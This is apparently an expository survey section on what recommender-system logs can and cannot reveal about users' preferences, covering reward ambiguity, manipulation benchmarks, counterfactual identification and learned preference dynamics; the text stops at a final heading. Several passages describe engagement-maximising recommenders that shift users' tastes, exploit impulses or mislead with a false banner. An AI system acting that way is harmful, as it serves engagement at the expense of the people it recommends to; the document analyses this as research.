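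Many ordinary explanations remain even if we rule out anti-rational people. In an example from Xavier O'Rourke, Alice and Bob are the last two players in a hand of poker. Alice has four tens and can lose only if Bob holds the two cards that would give him a straight flush. Bob has bet confidently, and Alice must either call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands, or fold and let him take the money. She may think a straight flush is too unlikely, or she may take Bob's confidence as a sign that he has one. She may want the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope that a win will put him in a good mood.

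| | Thinks her hand is better | Thinks Bob's hand is better |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the money | Call | Fold |
| Wants Bob to win | Fold | Call |

If Alice calls, we learn something about her belief and aim in combination, but not about either one separately. If we knew her aim, we could infer her belief from her move. Rawat and Rust similarly note that beliefs are easier to identify when rewards are known. Asking Alice may not help, since people have good reasons to lie about poker and attraction. Her earlier hands may not show her aim either, because she might have played to win so that Bob would later enjoy beating a strong opponent.

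It is still a good guess that Alice wants the money, because most people at a poker table do. But that guess comes from knowledge of poker players in general, not from her move. A streaming service faces the same problem when a viewer skips a documentary because she wrongly believes it lasts three hours, and it usually knows less about its viewers' beliefs than a poker player knows about her opponents'.

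Armstrong gives another example, which is closer to what recommenders do. A machine presses button 0 until an outsider flips a switch, then presses button 1 until the outsider flips it back. The machine may want to press button 0, so that the switch overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery would override a person's. It may want to press button 1, so that the switch frees it, as if from a tedious social obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing. The machine's complete program is compatible with all three interpretations, and none of them is absurd. When a recommendation leads someone to watch different videos from then on, the log is ambiguous in the same way.

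Companies can't avoid the problem by deferring to people's choices. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* that people make mistakes and also want different things. Taking every choice at face value does little about the mistakes. Steering everyone towards one supposedly better choice requires assumptions about what is good for all of them and leaves less room for those differences.

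### Users who watch more than they want to

According to *The Inversion Problem*, recommender systems predict clicks, but their designers hope to identify preferences. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and viewing times over-represent quick emotional reactions, so systems trained on them learn less about what people would want on reflection.

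Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model this concern mathematically. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl. They assume that the platform tries to make its users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misunderstanding users rather than from chasing profit.

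Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and watches a stream of items. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Items are worth v on average until the reflective self has had enough, and nothing after that. Watching each item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing.

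The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. The impulsive self then adds another p/(1 − p). The average session length T and the user's average utility U are therefore

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

U = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The reflective self anticipates U, so the user stays away if U would be negative. For example, two users, Lena and Omar, might both have v = 3.5 and W = 1.

| | Lena | Omar |
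|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, p | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance that the reflective self wants another, q | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average items watched | 6 | 6 |
| Average items wanted | 5 | 2 |
| Average utility of a session | 11.5 | 1 |

Swapping p and q leaves the probability of every session length unchanged, so the platform could not tell Lena from Omar even with an unlimited record of session lengths. It would treat them as equally satisfied, although Lena gets more than eleven times as much from each visit.

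A record of visits contains more information. If other activities become more attractive, so that W rises, Omar stops visiting once W passes about 1.17, while Lena keeps coming until about 2.92. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms watch for changes that lengthen sessions but drive some users away, since these probably make the content harder to stop watching without making it better. This inference assumes that the reflective self accurately predicts the impulsive self's watching time. People who underestimate how long they will watch would keep coming back to sessions they regret.

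In the model, longer sessions always mean happier users if p is zero and every item has the same value. Engagement is still a fairly good guide to what users want if p is small and values vary little. For instance, suppose p never exceeds 0.05, the average value of an item always lies within 0.1 of 3, and the best available content gives a user sessions of 5 items and a utility of 10. A theorem in the paper then implies that the user loses at most about 1.2 of that utility if the platform maximises session length.

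Engagement is no longer a reliable guide to utility when platforms can make content more compulsive. Suppose q is 0.5 and v is 3.5, and the platform gradually raises p from zero. Sessions lengthen from 2 items to 7 while utility falls from 5 to 0. If p rises any further, the user quits, and the company has no warning because engagement had risen steadily until then.

But more compulsive content may also be more enjoyable, so it is not always worse. If v = 3 + 2p, utility rises from 4 at p = 0 to 5 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero when p is about 0.88. Session length rises throughout, from 2 items to 3 to about 9.5 at those same points. The platform could therefore see engagement rise both when utility is rising and when it is falling.

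High engagement can be misleading even when content isn't compulsive. For example, a long series of instructional videos can keep people watching for an hour when a short one would have answered their question. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content gives users less value than the best content would, it must either be more compulsive or hold their interest for longer while giving them less value per item.

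All these conclusions depend on a normative assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual preferences, and they say that this is a choice. The choice is natural for someone who regrets three hours of celebrity gossip, but less so for someone who feels guilty about every evening not spent working. If we thought the second person's impulsive self had the better judgement, we would interpret the same long session as a success.

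Users may also change their behaviour to influence the recommender, which makes the log harder to interpret. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working. Suppose she impulsively plays 10 tracks once she starts a catchy playlist, but only 4 on a calm one. If she always accepts calm music, an algorithm that maximises listening time will favour the catchy playlist unless she accepts it less than 40% of the time. Her log will then show that she often refused music that would have kept her listening, because she was trying to change what the system offered her next.

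### Dividing clicks between understanding and manipulation

When a new recommender gets more clicks than the old one, it may have found more of what people like, or it may be exploiting their weaknesses. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, try to separate these possibilities with simulated users. They show each simulated user every item alone, before any other recommendations, and treat the probability of a click as the user's initial preference. The items with the highest probabilities are the user's favourites. They then run a recommender and record how often users click and what share of the clicks goes to favourites. They count it as manipulation if clicks rise and the favourites' share falls.

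In one of their simulations, users choose between a fast, expensive transport option, with a travel time of 0.1 and a price of 0.8, and a slow, cheap one, with a time of 0.8 and a price of 0.2. The simulated users try to avoid regret, which grows with every respect in which another option beats the one they choose. When they consider only these two options, the formula gives the fast one 39% of choices and the slow one 35%, with the rest choosing neither. Adding a decoy with a time of 1.0 and a price of 0.4, which is worse than the slow option in both respects, changes the shares to 33% for the slow option and 24% for the fast one, because the slow option looks good next to the decoy.

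Zhu and colleagues then used a simulator that other researchers had trained to imitate real clicks on lists of search results. They compared three recommendation algorithms with two extreme ways of ordering each list. One followed the users' initial preferences, and the other tried every order and chose whichever would get the most clicks. Half of the algorithms' training data came from each extreme.

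| Ordering | Share of items clicked | Share of clicks on favourites |
|---|---|---|
| By initial preference | 19.6% | 83.8% |
| DeepFM, which scores items separately | 20.1% | 74.7% |
| LambdaFM, which learns from pairs of items | 20.1% | 71.9% |
| SetRank, which considers the whole list | 20.3% | 72.9% |
| For the most clicks | 23.2% | 55.0% |

Per thousand items shown, ordering by initial preference gets about 196 clicks, roughly 164 of them on favourites. Ordering for clicks gets about 232, but only around 128 are on favourites. The three algorithms differ much less than these two extremes, and less consistently. SetRank got the most clicks, but fewer of LambdaFM's clicks were on favourites, and LambdaFM scored worse on an index of manipulation that combines both measures.

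Another test used logs of a game company's recommendations to simulate users whose preferences could change over several rounds. After training on data from a recommender built to maximise clicks, algorithms that kept track of recent clicks got more clicks than versions that did not, but a smaller share of those clicks went to favourites. With one algorithm, BERT4Rec, the click rate rose from 45.7% to 49.5% and the favourites' share fell from 69.5% to 61.1%. The pattern reversed when most of the training data came from recommendations based on users' initial preferences.

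Zhu and colleagues also measured how much each user's list of favourites had changed by the end, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a completely different list). The score was 0.77 with the BERT4Rec version that tracked recent clicks and 0.76 with the version that didn't. But it was 0.65 even when recommendations were based only on initial preferences, so most of the measured change did not require a recommender that pursued clicks.

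They conclude that real users can be manipulated, but they tested only simulators fitted to real users' logs. The division between understanding and manipulation also depends on an assumption they state at the start, that a user's behaviour truly reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Clicks on an item shown alone can then record what the user wanted before the recommender influenced them. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the assumption fixes the planner for one special situation, and the rewards follow from it.

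Even the clicks on single items partly depend on the design of the simulator. In the search simulator, users read each list from top to bottom, and only the items above a result can affect whether they click on it, so a result shown alone gets the same score as it would at the top of a full list. Real users, by contrast, can glance down the page before they decide.

The assumption also rules out the mistakes that concern Kleinberg and colleagues. If a lurid headline attracts clicks when it appears alone, the benchmark counts it as a favourite, and a recommender that shows more such headlines will seem to match its users' preferences well. Conversely, someone who initially ignores opera may come to love it after a recommender introduces a few good recordings. If she also clicks more as a result, the benchmark will count the change as manipulation, even if she is glad of it.

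## Which predictions survive when several models fit the same log?

Most of the users in the earlier examples considered only the item in front of them, but many real users plan ahead. One person starts a series partly for the nine episodes that follow the first, and another skips a video he would enjoy because he doesn't want fifty more like it. Suppose for now that such people are rational up to noise, meaning that they know what they want, have correct beliefs about what their actions lead to, and choose according to the logit formula. Even then, many models fit the same log. But a company may not need to know which model is right, because some predictions are the same under all of them.

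Economists model such people with dynamic discrete choice models, which attribute the randomness in choices to factors the researcher can't see. Machine learning researchers call the task of inferring rewards from sequences of actions inverse reinforcement learning, and a common version assumes that people get a bonus for varying their behaviour. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that with the usual noise distribution and matching scales, the two models give every sequence of situations and actions the same probability, so researchers can't use any log to tell them apart.

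Both models describe the person's situation as a state s, such as the episode a viewer has reached. An action a brings an immediate reward r(s,a) and leads to a next state s'. The long-run value of the action is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + δ E[V(s')],

where δ is the discount factor and V(s') is the value of being in the next state and choosing well from then on. The logit formula now applies to long-run values:

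log(P(a)/P(b)) = β(Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)).

Let β = 1, so that the unit of value is known. As Rawat and Rust explain, choice probabilities then reveal only the differences in long-run value between the actions available in each state. They don't reveal how much of a difference comes from the immediate reward and how much from what follows.

With two states and two actions, the model has four rewards, four probabilities for where the person believes each action leads, and one discount factor, δ, for a total of nine unknowns. (A formula in Rawat and Rust's survey gives eleven, which looks like a mistake.) The choices in the log provide only two numbers, the probability of the first action in each state. If researchers assume that people's beliefs are correct, they can estimate the four belief probabilities from what happened after each action. They usually assume a value for δ as well, but they must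 still infer four rewards from two probabilities.

### Two reasons for the same click

A video service offers Ruth and Sam a football clip. Clicking fills their feed with football from then on, and skipping leaves the feed as it was. Neither has any further choices, and both have a discount factor of δ = 0.5. Ruth values the clip at 1 and doesn't care what is in her feed afterwards. Sam gets nothing from the clip, but a football feed is worth 1 to him in every later period. Skipping is worth 0 to both.

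At the moment of the click, Sam's later rewards are worth 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, which adds up to 1. The click therefore has a long-run value of 1 for both of them, and both click 73% of the time.

Now the company changes its recommender so that clicks no longer affect the feed, and it tells its users. Ruth still clicks 73% of the time, but Sam no longer has any reason to prefer clicking, so his rate falls to 50%. The company could not have predicted from the old log which of the two would change. The forecast also depends on whether users know about the new rule. If the company said nothing, Sam would keep clicking 73% of the time until he noticed that his clicks no longer affected his feed.

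### Moving rewards through time

Ruth and Sam are an instance of a general ambiguity known as potential shaping. Take any reward function r, assign any number h(s) to each state, and define

r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + δ E[h(s')] − h(s).

The new reward function adds reward just before the person enters a state and subtracts reward once they are there. To turn Sam's rewards into Ruth's, let h be 2 for the football feed and 0 for everything else. The reward for clicking becomes 0 + 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 1. The reward for each later period with the football feed becomes 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 = 0. All the other rewards stay at 0.

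The payments and charges cancel along any path through the states, apart from the charge for the state the person is in now. Hence

Q_h(s,a) = Q(s,a) − h(s).

Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available in a state by the same amount, so the differences between actions and the choice probabilities don't change. Rawat and Rust credit this result to Ng and colleagues (1999) and add that if we know δ and people's beliefs but don't restrict rewards, the reward functions that fit the log are exactly those that shaping can produce from the true one.

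In one extreme case, h equals V, the person's own valuation of each state. The rewards are then the logarithms of the person's choice probabilities, as in the earlier example of Maya. Every state has a value of zero under these rewards, so someone who has them has no reason to plan ahead. We therefore can't tell from a log of this kind whether someone plans ahead unless we assume something about their rewards. We can't infer the discount factor δ either, because it makes no difference when every future is worth zero.

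Reward shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only while actions lead to the same states as before. Ruth's reward of 1 for clicking equals the reward that shaping gives in advance for entering a state that Sam values. When clicks stop leading to the football feed, Sam loses his reason to click, but Ruth still gets a reward of 1 for clicking.

### The Lucas critique

A new recommender policy changes the results of users' actions, so models that fit the log equally well can make different predictions once a company deploys it. The economist Robert Lucas described a related problem with government policy in 1976. He argued that patterns estimated under one policy can break down under another, because people base their decisions partly on what they expect the policy to do. The same objection applies to a statistical model that predicts clicks from past clicks, which would forecast that Ruth and Sam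 both keep clicking 73% of the time.

Lucas's argument encouraged economists to estimate the preferences and beliefs behind people's behaviour and then predict how they would act under the new policy. The football clip shows that this may not be enough. A researcher could fit Ruth's rewards to Sam's log, correctly compute the best behaviour under the new recommender, and still predict 73%. Rawat and Rust warn that a model of preferences with the wrong rewards can fail in the same way as a purely statistical one. Their example is a self-driving car that learns its rewards from city driving. It may drive badly in the countryside if its designers fail to separate what drivers want from how city traffic behaves.

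They also describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged robot. One method learned a reward that depended on how the robot's body moved, and the robot failed completely after the researchers disabled two of its legs. With a second method, designed to separate the underlying reward from the shaping term, the disabled robot learned to crawl. But the guarantee for the second method requires that actions have predictable results and that rewards depend only on the state. In the football clip example, a method that assumed rewards depend only on the state would always select Sam's rewards, which depend on what is in the feed, over Ruth's, which depend on the click, even when the user was Ruth.

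### Changes whose effects a log can predict

Economists call a prediction about what would happen under different conditions a counterfactual. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) works out which counterfactuals have the same answer under every model that fits the data. Its condition can be interpreted in terms of shaping. After the proposed change is made to two reward functions that fit the log, they predict the same behaviour exactly when they still differ only by shaping under the new rules.

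Suppose the video service pays a bonus worth 0.5 for each click. This raises the long-run value of clicking to 1.5 for both Ruth and Sam, and both click 82% of the time. Models that fit the same log always agree on the effect of adding a fixed amount to any reward, even if the amount differs between states and actions. To predict that effect, the company must know the amount in advance, in the same units as the rewards. If it pays in money, it also needs to know how much users value money. It may be able to estimate this if prices have varied in the past.

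A percentage change, by contrast, affects Ruth and Sam differently. If the service makes the clip itself twice as rewarding, Ruth's reward for clicking rises from 1 to 2, and her rate rises to 88%. Sam's rate stays at 73% because he got no reward from the clip to double.

| Change to the service | Ruth clicks | Sam clicks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% |
| Clicks stop affecting the feed | 73% | 50% |
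| Each click earns a bonus worth 0.5 | 82% | 82% |
| The clip becomes twice as rewarding | 88% | 73% |

Predictions survive when a change multiplies every reward by the same number or adds a fixed amount to each. Kalouptsidi and colleagues consider all changes that make the new rewards a weighted sum of the old ones plus a constant. They prove that, within this group, only multiplying and adding in this way are safe without checking what actions lead to. Any other change in the group requires checking how people move between states, and the conditions are usually hard to meet.

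Removing an option is also safe if the remaining options have the same consequences as before. A service with buttons for playing, saving and skipping could predict from its log what users would do without the save button. Adding an option is safe only if its rewards and consequences are a known mixture of those of existing options, as with a button that picks one of them at random.

Companies might also ask how teenagers would behave if they had adults' tastes. Even separate logs for the two groups generally do not identify the answer if clicks lead to different things for teenagers and adults. If clicks lead to the same things for both, researchers can predict the result of replacing all the teenagers' rewards with the adults', but not the result of replacing the rewards for only one action.

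For recommenders, the most important predictions are about how people would behave if their actions had different consequences. This behaviour is generally not identified, meaning that models that fit the same log can give different predictions. The main exception is a change in conditions that people can't influence. For example, a model could predict how firms would respond to more volatile demand if researchers already know how demand affects profits. A new recommender rarely fits this exception, because it changes how the feed responds to the user's own clicks.

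### How wrong a well-fitting model can be

To see how much the choice of model matters, Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulated a firm that decides each period whether to operate in a market. The firm pays 9 to enter, pays a fixed cost of 5.5 in each later period that it operates, and gets 10 for its equipment when it leaves. Researchers rarely have data on all three amounts, so they often assume one is zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues fitted one model that set the equipment's resale value to zero and another that set the fixed cost to zero. Both models reproduced the firm's behaviour exactly.

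| | True model | Resale value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entering | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Chance of entering when demand is low | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| With a subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| With a subsidy of 10% of the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

These two models are shaped versions of the true one. With the simulation's discount factor of 0.95, setting h to 10 for a firm that is already in the market produces the first, and setting it to −110 produces the second. In the first model, the entry cost is negative, so firms gain 0.5 by entering. A 10% cut to this "cost" reduces the gain, so the model predicts that fewer firms will enter. In the second model, 10% of the entry cost is more than 11, and the model predicts that the same percentage subsidy will make firms enter and leave constantly. The models make identical predictions about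 the subsidy of 0.9 because it adds a fixed amount.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same pattern in data on American farmland. Each year, the owner of a field decides whether to plant crops. One model assumed that leaving a field unplanted carried no switching costs. The other avoided this assumption by using farmland sale prices, on the view that a price reflects the long-run value of owning the land. Both models gave the same estimate of how much cropland would respond to a lasting 10% rise in crop returns, an elasticity of 0.57.

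The two models gave opposite predictions for a policy resembling a fertiliser tax, which raised the cost of replanting a field by a tenth of the benefit of resting it for a year. The model with land prices estimated that resting a field lowered the cost of planting it the next year from about $1,229 an acre to $1,119, and predicted that the tax would reduce cropland. The other model estimated that resting a field raised the cost from $722 to $2,584. This made the benefit negative and turned the tax into a subsidy, so the model predicted that cropland would grow by 32%. The land prices, a second source of data, also made it possible to test the assumption of zero switching costs. The researchers rejected it, though their test relies on its own assumptions about the land market.

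Models of forward-looking people can still make good predictions. Rawat and Rust cite two studies, by Todd and Wolpin in 2006 and by Lee and colleagues in 2026, in which models fitted to the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted the treatment group's behavior. Todd and Wolpin's experiment was a school subsidy in Mexico. A subsidy of a known amount is close to the kind of change whose effects can be predicted from a log, so this success is weaker evidence that such models can predict the effects of policies that change what people's actions lead to.

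Lee and colleagues studied readers of serial fiction, who weigh the price of the next episode against the pleasure of continuing. To make the rewards unique, they chose an anchor action, which is an option with an assumed value. They assumed that giving up on the story is always worth zero, which may be wrong if giving up late at night also means getting some sleep. This assumption would not affect a forecast of how readers respond to a known price rise, as long as the model correctly captured how much they care about money. But it could heavily affect a forecast of how they would respond if the service changed which episodes followed.

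### Predicting a range

When the models that fit the log disagree, researchers can report the full range of predictions. Suppose the video service knows that a user clicks on the football clip 73% of the time, but not whether she is more like Ruth or Sam. Let c be the immediate reward for the click and f the reward in each later period with a football feed. With δ = 0.5, the log implies that c + f = 1. After the service stops clicks from affecting the feed, the long-run value of clicking is c alone. If c could be any number, the new click rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If the service assumes that the user dislikes neither the clip nor the football feed, c must lie between 0 and 1, and the click rate between 50% and 73%. If it also assumes that at least half of the click's appeal is immediate, the range narrows to between 62% and 73%.

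*Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for much larger models. A researcher chooses the assumptions, the change to consider and the outcome of interest, such as average welfare. An algorithm then searches for the lowest and highest values of that outcome among all models that satisfy the assumptions and fit the data. The paper also shows how to allow for the uncertainty from a limited sample.

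They applied it to an earlier comparison of export subsidies by Das, Roberts and Tybout, who found that subsidising export revenue gave the highest net return and subsidising the cost of starting to export the lowest. The ranking survived when Kalouptsidi and colleagues dropped several of the original assumptions. But it depended on assuming that what a firm recovers when it stops exporting does not vary with its circumstances. Without that assumption, subsidising the cost of starting could be the best policy. Fitting a single model would not have revealed that the ranking depended on this assumption.

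Machine learning researchers have started to work with sets of models too. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues replace the logit formula with a stated limit on how far each observed person falls short of the best possible behaviour. They then keep every reward function consistent with all of these limits. Observing another person never enlarges the set, and it certainly shrinks the set if that person has a low enough limit and often does things nobody else in the data has done.

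For a company with logs of many users, this method has two drawbacks. It assumes that everyone pursues the same rewards, but Ruth and Sam want different things. It is also designed to recover rewards that would make the best behaviour optimal under the existing rules, so reward functions in the final set can still make different predictions when the rules change.

### Predicting behaviour and judging its value

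A company may be able to predict what users will do without knowing whether they will be better off. Suppose the video service unexpectedly replaces the football feeds of everyone who has already clicked. These users have no choices left in the example, so every model predicts their behaviour correctly. But Ruth loses nothing, while Sam loses 1 in every period, which is worth 2 in total from the moment of the change.

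Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues prove more generally that identifying behaviour is necessary, but not sufficient, for identifying the change in people's welfare. When a fixed amount is added to a reward, models that fit the same log predict the same behaviour and the same change in welfare. The bonus of 0.5 for clicking, for example, raises the value of being offered the clip by about 0.39 for both Ruth and Sam. When all rewards are multiplied by the same number, the models still predict the same behaviour but can predict different changes in welfare. If all of Ruth's and Sam's rewards double, both click 88% of the time, but the value of already having a football feed rises from 2 to 4 for Sam and stays at 0 for Ruth.

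Welfare in these results means what people expect to get, given correct beliefs. This makes the models particularly unsuited to judging manipulation, which often works by giving people false beliefs. For example, Vera uses a version of the service in which clicks never affect the feed. The clip is worth nothing to her, so she clicks on it half the time. The service then adds a banner falsely promising that a click will bring her more of the football she likes. If she believes the banner and values the promised football at 1, her click rate rises to 73%.

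The log shows that clicking and skipping lead to the same feed. An analyst who assumes that Vera's beliefs are correct will therefore conclude that the banner made the click itself worth 1 to her, as a better clip might have, and raised the value of the offer by about 0.62. In fact Vera gets nothing extra from clicking, and the banner sometimes leads her to click when she has a reason to skip. If we treat the randomness in her choices as passing moods, as economists do, the banner makes her worse off by about 0.11. The analyst's model would still predict her clicks perfectly as long as she believed the banner.

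## Can logs show that a system changed what its users want?

Suppose a woman who watched little football a year ago now watches a lot of it, after a recommender kept offering it to her. The recommender may have given her a taste for football, or it may have revealed a taste she already had. In the first case, her preferences changed in response to what she saw, an example of preference dynamics. In some cases, we cannot determine which happened from a log of her choices, however long it is.

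### Two populations with the same log

A service repeatedly offers its users the same kind of video, and each time a user either clicks or skips. In one population, everyone starts out alike, with an imaginary urn containing one ball marked "click" and one marked "skip". At each offer, the user draws a ball at random, clicks or skips accordingly, then puts the ball back and adds another of the same kind. Each click therefore makes a click at the next offer more likely.

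In the other population, each user's probability p of clicking never changes, and the values of p are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

In the first population, the chance of two clicks in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. In the second it is the average of p² over all values of p, which is also 1/3. Longer sequences match too. In both populations, any particular sequence of k clicks and m skips has probability

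k! m! / (k + m + 1)!

For the urns, k! comes from the growing number of click balls, m! from the growing number of skip balls, and the denominator from the total number of balls. For the fixed users, the formula is the average of pᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ over their click rates p. Following each person forever would not distinguish the two groups, because each urn user's click rate eventually settles at some value, and these values are also spread evenly from 0 to 1.

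The populations would respond differently to something the service has never done. Suppose it plays the video to everyone before their first choice, and watching it affects people just as a click would. Each urn gains a click ball, so the chance of a click rises to 2/3, while the fixed users still click half the time on average.

| | Urn users | Fixed users |
|---|---|---|
| Click on the first offer | 1/2 | 1/2 |
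| Two clicks in a row | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Click again after choosing to click | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Click after forced exposure | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The third row is the same for both kinds of user, but for different reasons. An urn user who clicks once is more likely to click again because the first click changed her. A fixed user is too, but because people who click once tend to have a high p.

Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls the first pattern true state dependence and the second spurious state dependence. He was studying employment, where the distinction matters for policy. A temporary job scheme can lower unemployment for years if being out of work makes people less employable, but its effect ends with the scheme if some people were always more likely to be out of work.

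### When the order of choices helps

Heckman points out that the two populations match only if clicks and skips add the same number of balls. Suppose instead that a click adds a ball and a skip adds nothing. A click followed by a skip then has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and a skip followed by a click has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If users' tastes are fixed, the two orders are equally likely. A large enough log would therefore rule out fixed tastes, provided nothing else was changing the urns.

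But ruling out fixed tastes does not show that the clicks caused the change. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (De Paula and Tamer, 2026) shows that in a model with stable tastes and independent choices, the order of choices does not matter as long as people's circumstances stay the same. If the order does matter, past choices may be affecting later ones, moods may be carrying over from one day to the next, or tastes may be changing by themselves. Heckman also uses an urn to describe this last case, with someone replacing some of the balls at random regardless of what the user draws. The tastes of a new father who starts watching cartoons with his daughter may be changing in this way.

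An analyst who assumes the wrong model can also be confident in a wrong answer. De Paula and Tamer derive an index of the share of variation in choices that comes from lasting differences between people. The index equals 1/3 for both populations in the table, even though the urn users all started out identical. It is correct only if past choices don't affect later ones.

Stronger assumptions can separate the two explanations. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* is one of many papers on how to do this in logit models, where researchers can estimate both people's lasting differences and the effect of their past choices if the histories are long enough. Heckman applied a related model to seven years of data on married women's employment. Two-thirds of the women in the full sample had worked in every year or in none, which either explanation could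 account for. He concluded that past work made later work more likely among women aged 45 to 59, but that methods that poorly accounted for differences between women greatly overstated this effect. His model assumed that the unobserved influences on employment were normally distributed, and he notes that the model would not be identified if their distribution could take any form and change over time.

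### Learning preference dynamics from choices

Carroll and colleagues, whose procedure for forecasting the effects of a new recommender came up earlier, try to learn from a log how users' preferences change. They describe each user by a hidden internal state, which contains her current preferences and anything else that affects her future behaviour, such as what she expects her feed to show next. At each step she chooses an item from a list according to her preferences, and her state then changes in a way that depends on the list. This is a type of hidden Markov model, in which researchers observe the lists and choices but never the states.

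A neural network takes the history of lists and choices and produces a belief b(u), which gives a probability to each set of preferences u that the user might now have. The predicted probability of a choice is then

P(choice) = Σ P(choice | u, list) b(u),

where the sum runs over all possible u. The first factor is the choice model, which Carroll and colleagues assume they know. In their experiments it is the logit formula, adjusted for how common each kind of item is in the list. They train the network until the predicted choices match the recorded ones. The log contains no record of anyone's preferences, so the choice model is what makes b(u) a belief about preferences rather than just an intermediate step in predicting clicks.

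They explain in an appendix why they consider this assumption almost necessary. A standard algorithm, Baum–Welch, learns the hidden dynamics and the link between states and observations at the same time. But they describe it as requiring linear dynamics and a known number of dimensions for the hidden state, and they expect real users to meet neither condition.

Even with a correct choice model, logs may not be enough to identify users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge in another appendix that several different beliefs about preferences can lead to exactly the same choice probabilities, so the correct belief may be unidentifiable. In the urn example, the network's belief after one click could be that the user now has a click probability of exactly 2/3, or that she has a fixed but unknown click probability with an expected value of 2/3. Both beliefs predict the next choice equally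 well, and continue to do so as they are updated after each later choice, so training on choices does not favor either.

Carroll and colleagues report that this was not a problem in their experiments. They restricted the beliefs to mixtures of a few bell-shaped curves, which was enough to steer the network towards good answers.

### The test on simulated users

Nobody can directly observe a real person's true preferences, so the researchers tested the method on simulated users. Preferences and items are directions on a circle, and a user values an item most when it points the same way as her preferences. Users gradually adopt preferences that would make them happier with the feed they expect, following a rule adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences. Their rationality level β, which determines how reliably they choose the items they value most, depends on where their preferences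 are on the circle, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. More reliable choices produce more engagement, so a recommender that maximises engagement has an incentive to move users' preferences towards 270°.

Carroll and colleagues used a log of 10,000 simulated histories, each 10 steps long, and trained on 7,500 of them. They judged a recommender by adding up the value of the items its users chose, which they measured in three ways: by the preferences users had at the time, by the preferences they started with, and by the "natural" preferences they would have developed if the lists had been random. A recommender that changes people's tastes a great deal can do well on the first measure and badly on the other two.

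They first trained four recommenders directly on the simulated users and scored them using the true dynamics. Two were myopic, maximising only the immediate reward, and two used reinforcement learning to maximise the total reward over time. In each pair, the reward was engagement alone for one recommender and the sum of all three measures for the other.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
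|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, all three measures | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, all three measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The second recommender got the most engagement, but its users were choosing items with slightly negative value by the standards of their initial or natural preferences. The last recommender's high total is less informative than it looks, since it was trained to maximise that total. Random lists are also a debatable standard for how preferences would develop naturally. Carroll and colleagues offer them as a rough approximation to having no recommender, and accept that the measure will penalise some harmless changes.

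A company would have to estimate these scores with a model learned from its log. It might also have to train new recommenders on that model instead of on real people. The next table compares the true and estimated scores of the recommenders that used reinforcement learning.

| Trained on | Goal | True total | Estimated total | True natural score | Estimated natural score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
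| Simulated users | Engagement | 6.33 | 8.91 | −1.09 | 2.05 |
| Simulated users | All three measures | 16.05 | 14.87 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| Learned model | Engagement | 3.36 | 7.17 | −1.83 | 1.48 |
| Learned model | All three measures | 15.52 | 15.15 | 4.43 | 4.41 |

The learned model correctly ranked the two recommenders that pursued all three measures far above the two that pursued engagement alone. This ranking is useful if a company only needs to decide whether to penalise preference shifts. Carroll and colleagues say that the model preserved the order of the recommenders. That is true when a recommender that pursued all three measures is compared with one that pursued engagement alone, but the model swapped the top two.

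The sizes of the scores were less reliable, and the largest errors made the worst recommenders look better. The model gave the first recommender 8.91 instead of 6.33, and the third 7.17 instead of 3.36. It also estimated positive natural scores for both when the true ones were negative, so a company that used these estimates to reject recommenders with negative natural scores would have approved both. Checking the accuracy of the engagement estimates would not have revealed the problem with the third recommender, because the model put its engagement at 6.49, very close to the true 6.40.

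### Why real users are harder

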